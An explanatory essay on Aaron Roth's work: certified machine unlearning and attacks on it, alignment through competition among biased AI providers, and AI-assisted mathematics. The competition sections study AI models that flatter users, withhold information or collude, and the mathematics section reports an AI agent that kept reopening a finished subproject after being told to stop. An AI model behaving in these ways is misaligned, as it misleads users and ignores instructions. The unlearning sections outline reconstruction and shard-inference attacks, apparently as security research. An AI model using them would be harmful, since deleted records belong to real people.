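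The small errors left after each deletion do not pile up, even over thousands of requests. Starting from the exact mean, the first deletion leaves an error of at most 0.0101/32 = 0.00032. The second starts with that error plus a new shift, and leaves at most (0.00032 + 0.0101)/32 = 0.00033. The bound then levels off at the distance d where d = (d + 0.0101)/32, which is 0.0101/31, or about 0.00033.

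A fixed amount of noise is therefore enough, however many deletion requests arrive. If retraining would give the exact mean, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0017 gives ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, according to the formula in Neel and colleagues' proof. Without the gradient steps, the noise would have to mask the whole shift of 0.0101, and its standard deviation would be 31 times as large.

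The update saves a modest amount of computation here. Retraining from an arbitrary guess could take 12 steps to get as close as the update gets in five, and every step reads all the remaining data. The advantage is larger for problems where the bowl may have a flat bottom. Neel and colleagues handle these by adding a penalty that makes the bowl curve everywhere. By their bounds, if the dataset is then 32 times as large, retraining to the same accuracy takes about four times as many steps, while each update takes the same number as before.

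### Secret state and the limits of the method

Neel and colleagues call an unlearning algorithm strong if its accuracy doesn't deteriorate as requests accumulate and the computation per request grows at most logarithmically with the number of earlier requests. With a weak algorithm, the computation needed to keep accuracy steady grows much faster, as a power of that number. They describe all earlier methods as weak. The procedure in the example is strong because five steps are enough for both the first request and the ten-thousandth.

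That procedure keeps a secret state, the saved mean without noise. The saved mean may be off by 0.0003 in a direction that depends on the deleted record, so an intruder who read it could learn something that is hidden in the published model. Perfect unlearning requires everything the algorithm saves to meet the guarantee. To achieve this, the company has to start each update from the noisy published model and take some extra steps to recover from the noise. Neel and colleagues proved that this works when the bowl curves everywhere, but their techniques did not extend usefully to bowls with flat bottoms.

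They also give a distributed version for models with many parameters. It draws a random sample of the data, splits the sample into parts, trains a model on each part and publishes a noisy average of the models. A deletion affects only a few parts, so the same amount of computation allows more gradient steps on each affected part.

All these versions need convexity, which linear and logistic regression have but neural networks do not. A neural network's error surface has many valleys, and retraining without one record could end in a different valley from the original model. A few steps from the old parameters are then not guaranteed to lead anywhere near the retrained ones. For convex models, *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) uses a variant of the method and reports that, to its authors' knowledge, it still has the best rates for deleting large groups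 of records.

### When a model's output prompts the deletions

Gupta and colleagues, who include Roth and his two coauthors from 2020, set out to close a gap in many unlearning guarantees. Earlier proofs for neural networks assumed that people's deletion requests did not depend on the models the company had published. But people may well request deletion because of what a model revealed about them. If a security researcher shows that a model exposes a particular group of users, that group will send more requests.

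Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA, a deletion method for any kind of model. SISA splits the training data at random into "shards", trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. After a deletion, the company retrains only the model whose shard held the record. If deletion requests are independent of the random split, the resulting models have exactly the same distribution as if the company had retrained all of them.

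Gupta and colleagues used an artificial dataset that contains every record twice to show how this fails. The data is split into three shards, and each shard's model memorizes its own records. The models' vote is right about a record only if its two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. If everyone whose record the vote gets right asks for deletion, the remaining models are wrong about every record that is left. Full retraining would split the data afresh and be right about two-thirds of those records, so the two results are easy to tell apart.

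Their remedy uses differential privacy to protect the algorithm's own random choices, such as which record went into which shard, rather than the training data it usually protects. If the published predictions reveal almost nothing about those choices, deletion requests based on the predictions can't depend much on the choices. The old guarantee then still holds, with somewhat worse parameters. The company adds noise to the models' vote and tracks the privacy loss from each prediction. When the total loss reaches its limit, the company must retrain everything with a new random split. With a total ε of 0.5, a δ of one in a million and an ε of 0.001 per prediction, that happens after about 2,260 predictions.

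The researchers also attacked SISA on three standard image datasets, in a setting where the models were public. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about images they trained on, so the researchers guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model gave the correct label the highest confidence. They deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards, then checked whether the models for those shards had become less accurate than the others. This would happen half the time after full retraining, but it happened at a detectably different rate with SISA.

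Modest noise during training defeated the attack and reduced accuracy only slightly. This is encouraging, but a stronger attack might still have worked, and the noise was far below the level the theorem requires. Gupta and colleagues concede that the theorem's constants are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings, and they recommend that companies state their parameters whenever they advertise a deletion guarantee. The basic version of Descent-to-Delete was never vulnerable to this kind of attack, because it draws fresh noise after each request.

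### When deletion exposes the record

Deletion can also harm the person who asks for it. Suppose the mean of 100 numbers is 0.500, and after one person leaves it is 0.496. The total has fallen from 50 to about 49.1, so the missing number was about 0.9. Perfect retraining doesn't prevent this, because the exact change in the mean reveals the number.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, a team that included Kearns and Roth, extended this subtraction to linear regression. Let β⁺ and β⁻ be the model's parameters before and after the deletion, x the deleted person's features (such as age and education), and C a matrix that records how the features vary together in the training data. Then

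C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx,

where α is a single unknown number. The left side therefore gives the deleted record up to scale. Regression models usually include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, and this fixes the scale.

The attacker needs the parameters of both models, not just the ability to query them. The attacker doesn't know C, but can estimate it from public data drawn from the same population as the training data. The researchers tested the attack on 2018 income data from the American Community Survey for New York, California and Texas. They deleted one person at a time, retrained the model fully after each deletion, and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly.

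On the same survey data, a leading attack that tries only to tell whether a person was in the training set did little better than guessing when given only a single model. These simple models therefore seemed safe until someone had their data deleted. The reconstruction attack was less exact on logistic regression and image classifiers, but it still recovered many records closely. A company could make reconstruction harder by handling many deletions at once, because the change in the parameters would then mix several people's data.

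Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy as a defense. The noise in Descent-to-Delete already limited this kind of leak, and in 2020 Neel and colleagues stated that the published models before and after a deletion were together (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. The worked example casts doubt on that figure. With noise of 0.0017 on each published mean, an attacker could estimate the deleted number with a standard error of about 0.25, which is usually accurate enough to tell a 0 from a 1. For differential privacy at ε = 1, the noise would have to hide the full shift of 0.0101 instead of the leftover 0.0003. A company that wants both guarantees must therefore give up more accuracy than deletion alone requires.

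### Neural networks and language models

For neural networks, researchers have mostly used approximate methods that come without a proof. In a 2023 competition, nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove people's photographs from a model that guesses age from faces, in about a fifth of the time retraining would take. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) found in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that the best entries beat existing methods. But they could only estimate ε by trying to tell the unlearned models from retrained ones, and a better test might have found a larger value.

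Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, ran a test of this kind on a small image classifier. For a method that continues training on the remaining images, they showed that ε must be at least 81.5 when the deleted images are a random sample. That makes the guarantee worthless, since it lets probabilities differ by a factor of e^81.5, which is more than 10^35. A method with a proof for convex models did even worse on this non-convex one, at 142.5. An unproven method that works by raising the model's error on the deleted data also failed on images, at 79.5, but scored only 0.17 on Shakespeare's text.

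Two methods whose proofs do cover neural networks passed the audit. One, from *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), limits the size of the parameters and adds noise during further training on the remaining data. Passing is weak evidence by itself, because the audit also found almost nothing when the researchers set that method's target ε to 100,000. The reason to trust these methods is their proofs, which Sarmasarkar and colleagues find for only a handful of methods on non-convex models. They tested these two only on images.

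Nobody appears to have a comparable guarantee for the data used in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a large language model learns from general text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes methods like SISA that give verifiable guarantees, but they mainly cover training that comes after pretraining.

In the strongest result of this sort, *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) recorded every detail of such a later training run, then replayed it from a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before it saw the deleted records) with those records blanked out. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result matched a separate run without the records bit for bit. But the company has to plan for this before training starts, and the method may save very little time. Deleting a random 5% of the records took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the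 original run. Deleting even 20 scattered records would mean replaying about 95% of the training on average. The method also adds no noise, so it doesn't protect against someone comparing the model before and after the deletion.

Most of what researchers call unlearning in language models has a different aim. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that these methods mainly stop a model from giving certain answers, and that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for matching a retrained model. They imagine a company that trains a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission. The company could then teach the model to fail on those problems, though the model would keep the general skill it gained from them, and a test that only checks for wrong answers would count this as success.

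Several popular benchmarks work this way. WMDP measures whether a model gets worse at questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which may be useful for safety but involves no set of deleted records. TOFU does compare the model with a retrained one, but some later studies that use it omit the comparison. Models often reproduce supposedly forgotten material when someone rephrases the question, asks in another language or trains the model a little further.

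Yoon and colleagues' distinction matters for the law too, because a person who asks for erasure may get only a model that declines to mention them. Enforcement has settled little so far. Xu and colleagues note that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the decision was overturned after a court challenge. They also warn that changing a model's parameters may no longer be enough. An AI agent can keep the same information in its memory, in search indexes and in records of past conversations, and can retrieve it from any of these after it has been removed from the model.

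## AI alignment, competition between providers, and AI in research

In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), Kearns and Roth listed AI safety among the goals that still lacked a convincing definition. In autumn 2026, Roth is teaching a course called The Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Most researchers try to align one system at a time, but Roth and his coauthors have asked whether people could get the benefits of an aligned system by choosing among several misaligned ones.

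Roth wrote *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first appeared in 2025) with Natalie Collina, Surbhi Goel, Emily Ryu and Mirah Shi. The paper starts from the incentives of AI companies. Even a company that knew how to align a model perfectly might prefer one that promotes its own products or politics. The paper gives a condition on the whole market and proves what follows if the condition holds, whereas in Roth's work on privacy and fairness, designers impose a constraint on an algorithm.

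### Market alignment

A utility function is a numerical score for how good each outcome is for a person, company or AI system. Here the score depends on the user's action a, such as prescribing a drug, and on an unknown state of the world y, such as the patient's illness. Let u be the user's utility function and U₁, …, U_k those of the k providers, with all scores between 0 and 1. Market alignment holds with error ε if there are weights w₁, …, w_k that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

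|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In other words, some weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goal, even if no single provider's goal does. Nobody has to know the weights, which matter only in the proofs.

The paper's main example is a doctor who takes advice from models that drug companies sponsor. Suppose there are two companies, and let b be a bias that adds 0.2 to the score of drug A and subtracts 0.2 from the score of drug B. Company A values u + b and company B values u − b. For one patient, the scores might look like this:

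| | Drug A | Drug B | No drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to the patient (u) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Company A (u + b) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Company B (u − b) | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average of the companies | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Each company wants to sell its own drug, even though this patient would do best with neither. But the companies' biases cancel out when averaged, so market alignment holds with ε = 0.

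No mixture recovers u if both companies are biased in the same direction. If each company also adds 0.1 to the score of any prescription, for example, the averages become 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, which puts drug B ahead of no drug. The smallest error achievable with any weights and constant is then ε = 0.05.

### How competition helps the user

Collina and colleagues model the market as a game:

1. All the providers commit to their models at the same time.
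2. The user learns how each model behaves and decides how to question them.
3. She talks to the models, which have information she lacks, and then chooses an action.
4. Her action determines how well she and all the providers do.

They study the game's Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing its own model while the others keep theirs.

The central proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user does more than 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Any provider could make her better off by switching to the model that an aligned provider would offer. The mixture of the providers' utilities stays within ε of hers (apart from the constant), so it would rise too, and at least one provider would gain from the switch. But no provider can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off. In the table, if the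 models led the doctor to prescribe drug B, company A would gain by revealing that the patient needs no drug.

This argument requires the outcome to be the same whichever provider switches. The paper's three main results ensure this in different ways, and all three assume market alignment with error ε.

| What the user does | What else must be true | Her utility in every equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
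| Questions all the models and acts optimally | An aligned model could teach her the best action | Within 2ε of what an aligned model would give her |
| Reports her honest estimates, then picks better actions more often but not always | Her information and the models' information largely substitute for each other | Within 2ε, plus two other error terms, of the best possible with everyone's information |
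| Tests all the models, then uses only the best one | Nothing further | Within 2ε of what an aligned model would give her |

The result for a user who doesn't always pick the best action sounds the most realistic, but it requires unrealistically long conversations. One of the extra error terms shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. According to the paper's formula, even with perfect market alignment and only two possible actions, the theorem guarantees her nothing until the conversation exceeds 10^16 rounds. Shorter conversations may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't prove that.

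The result is stronger when the user picks a single model, much as a hospital might test several products before signing a contract. But it assumes that providers care only about what the user ends up doing, whether or not she uses their model, while real companies also want her subscription.

The providers also have to take one another into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who gets advice from a prosecution model and a defense model, when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. Suppose each side designs its model as if it were the judge's only adviser. The prosecution's model gives no information, because a judge with no information would convict everyone. The defense's model labels all the innocent defendants "innocent", along with half of the guilty ones, which is just few enough for the judge to acquit everyone with that label. Even with both models, the judge gets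 a third of the verdicts wrong, the same share as if she convicted everyone. A prosecution that knew about the defense's model would gain by revealing who was guilty.

### Evidence that markets meet the condition

Market alignment could arise because companies have opposing commercial interests, as in the drug example, or because many developers aim for the user's goals and miss in random directions, so that their errors average out. For the second case, Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many models are enough. With 10 actions, 100 states and ε = 0.1, 530 models are enough to be 95% sure that their simple average is close enough. A well-chosen mixture might need fewer. But the formula assumes independent errors, and companies that train similar models on similar text probably make many of the same mistakes.

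The researchers tested the condition on three datasets:

- **ETHICS.** They had GPT-4.1-mini score 1,000 moral scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and treated its scores as the user's. They then created 100 "providers" by rewording the prompt. The best mixture of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single provider.
- **MovieLens.** The user's scores were the average ratings that real people gave to films, and the providers were again 100 versions of a prompt. The best mixture cut the error by about 71%, or 75% if the weights did not have to add up to 1. A simple average did worse than the best single provider.
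- **OpinionQA.** This dataset contains Americans' answers to Pew surveys and the answers of nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people on each of four surveys, the best weighted combination of models came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did.

These results support the idea that a mixture can be much better aligned than any of its parts. They are weaker evidence about the AI market, because rewordings of a prompt don't have commercial interests, and the "human" in the ETHICS test was a language model. The theorems limit the error for every action and state, whereas the experiments measured only the average error. A small average could hide large errors on the questions where companies have money at stake.

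The researchers also computed equilibria for small artificial games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and in most cases she gained significantly when a second provider joined the first.

### Users who want different things

The model in the first paper has only one user. Its sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel, Roth and Shi, 2026), examines whether competition can also serve many users who disagree. It compares two kinds of market. In a personalized market, a provider can offer each user a different model, as with chatbots that remember their users. In an anonymous market, everybody gets the same model, as with models that anyone can download.

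Their basic condition is a version of market alignment for many users. Each provider's utility must be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be roughly a mixture of the providers' parts for that user. In a personalized market, this condition ensures that each user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with an aligned model that has only the information the providers share. If one user were doing badly, some provider would gain by offering that user a better model without changing anyone else's.

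In an anonymous market, the same condition can leave every user with useless answers. In one example, a question has 20 equally likely answers. Each of two users gets a payoff of 1 for acting on the right answer, 0.1 for playing safe and nothing for a wrong guess, so a user with no information will play safe. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 is right and 2/3 if user 2 plays safe. Provider 2 has the opposite preferences.

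| | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | User 1 | User 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both providers stay silent | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Provider 1 tells both users | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Provider 1 tells only user 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Each provider tells its preferred user | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

In an anonymous market, where providers must treat both users alike, neither provider gains by revealing the answer if both are withholding it. If they can personalize, provider 1 gains by telling user 1 and provider 2 gains by telling user 2, so both users learn the answer and both providers end up worse off. The two users in this example want the same thing, and the conflict is between the providers. The anonymous market also has another equilibrium, in which both models reveal the answer, because neither provider can then hide it alone.

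Collina and colleagues can protect users of anonymous models under a stronger condition, that each provider's utility is roughly a mixture of the users' utilities. If the providers can also reveal everything they know, every user is again nearly as well off as with an aligned model. But when the researchers treated political groups in OpinionQA as users and language models as providers, the error was about 30–40% larger under this condition. The guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that is large when some group gets little weight from every provider. With a single provider, that factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000 for the worst-served group, though adding one or two providers greatly reduced it.

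A new user can also undo the protection in an anonymous market, because a provider may start withholding information from everyone to influence the newcomer. In a personalized market, the original users keep their guarantee. Personalization can still be unsafe without competition. The sequel cites earlier work in which a single provider that can send private messages exploits each user separately.

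### Where the argument could fail

Biases that all providers share are the most direct problem. In the drug example, the shared preference for prescribing gave ε = 0.05, so under the theorem, the doctor can fall short by as much as 0.1, the full size of the shared bias. Adding more companies would not help if they all had the same preference. This could easily happen in the AI market, since every company that charges by use gains when people rely on its models more.

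Collusion is another risk. In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone, but providers may still gain by changing together. In the example with 20 answers, silence gives both providers twice the payoff of competition, so they have a reason to agree to stay silent. They couldn't enforce the agreement in a game they play once, but real companies release new models every few months and could punish a rival that broke it.

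The theory also works only if users can judge quality. Collina and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the user makes the best use of the models and draws correct conclusions from what she learns. Even when their user sometimes picks a worse action, she has accurate beliefs about her options. If she can't tell honest advice from flattery, a provider that switches to honesty may not win her over, and no provider has a reason to switch. This is probably the most serious gap, because people most need an aligned model when they can't check its answers themselves.

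Finally, the guarantees in these papers cover users, not the people users might harm. Someone who wants help with fraud also has a utility function. If every provider refuses to help, that refusal counts as a shared bias, and the theorem gives little reason to expect competition to remove it. But if providers differ enough for market alignment to hold, competition would also give the fraudster the benefits of a model fully aligned with their goals. The models in these games only give advice and a person makes every decision, so the theorems don't cover an AI system that acts on its own against everyone's wishes, although in the first paper the strategic players can be AI systems whose training went wrong.

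Within these limits, the papers answer their question by proving that a user can benefit from competition even if no provider shares her goals. No one knows whether any real market meets the condition. Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit a market for it or train models to satisfy it.

### AI in mathematical research

For the first competition paper, the authors used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write code and prove lemmas (smaller results used in a larger proof), then reviewed the output. Kearns and Roth describe this way of working in *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, a March 2026 essay for Amazon Science. They wrote it as Amazon Scholars, academics who also work for the company. Amazon has an interest in AI's success, but the essay is frank about AI's failures.

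In the summer of 2025, Kearns and Roth used AI agents to write a 50-page paper in three weeks that would normally have taken months. They already knew the outline of the proofs. They described each argument in a few sentences, and the AI turned the description into precise definitions, theorems and proofs. It also proved a lemma they hadn't known about, which simplified one of their main arguments. They write that AI has contributed crucial ideas to their more recent papers.

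They estimated that the AI's proofs were correct "perhaps only three-quarters of the time". An expert can often spot the mistake and get the AI to fix it, but if a paper relied on ten unchecked proofs with independent errors, all ten would be correct only about 6% of the time. The AI also failed in stranger ways. It kept suggesting a return to a finished subproject after they had repeatedly told it to stop, and it could write complex code quickly but then spend hours failing to print which step of a loop was running.

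The error rate comes from tools that have since improved a great deal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes a series of AI results from July 2026, including counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. On August 1, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. These successes don't give a new error rate, because the failed attempts aren't listed. Still, in 2025 the AI mostly filled in arguments that Kearns and Roth had already sketched, and a year later AI was settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

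Kearns and Roth's worries about training and peer review don't depend much on the error rate. Doctoral students learn which approaches are promising by struggling through technical details, and they can now hand that work to AI. Kearns and Roth suggest requiring junior researchers to write papers without AI, perhaps alongside separate training in how to use it. They compare this to teaching children arithmetic without calculators.

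Kearns and Roth see peer review mainly as a way to direct researchers' limited attention to the work most worth building on. AI makes it easy to produce papers that look polished, and reviewers must work hard to discover that a paper is wrong or dull. As a short-term fix, they propose automated checks for correctness, so that reviewers can concentrate on whether a result is interesting. This would help with wrong papers, but as AI gets better at proofs, more of the dull papers will be correct and pass the checks, so the burden on reviewers could keep growing.

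### What Roth has said about AI risk

Roth does not appear to have said publicly how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is, when AI might surpass people overall, or whether companies should pause development. He and Kearns asked what research will look like over the next two years and wrote only that "all we can confidently predict is 'different'".

Roth's homepage lists him as a research scientist at Resolution, probably the new nonprofit of that name that works on aligning superintelligence. The nonprofit's founders write that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years and that alignment may not be ready in time. They want theory and experiments to provide confidence before anyone trains such a system, and they list game theory and mechanism design (designing rules for self-interested participants) among the areas that could help. Roth's research fits that plan, but he has not publicly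 endorsed the founders' timeline.
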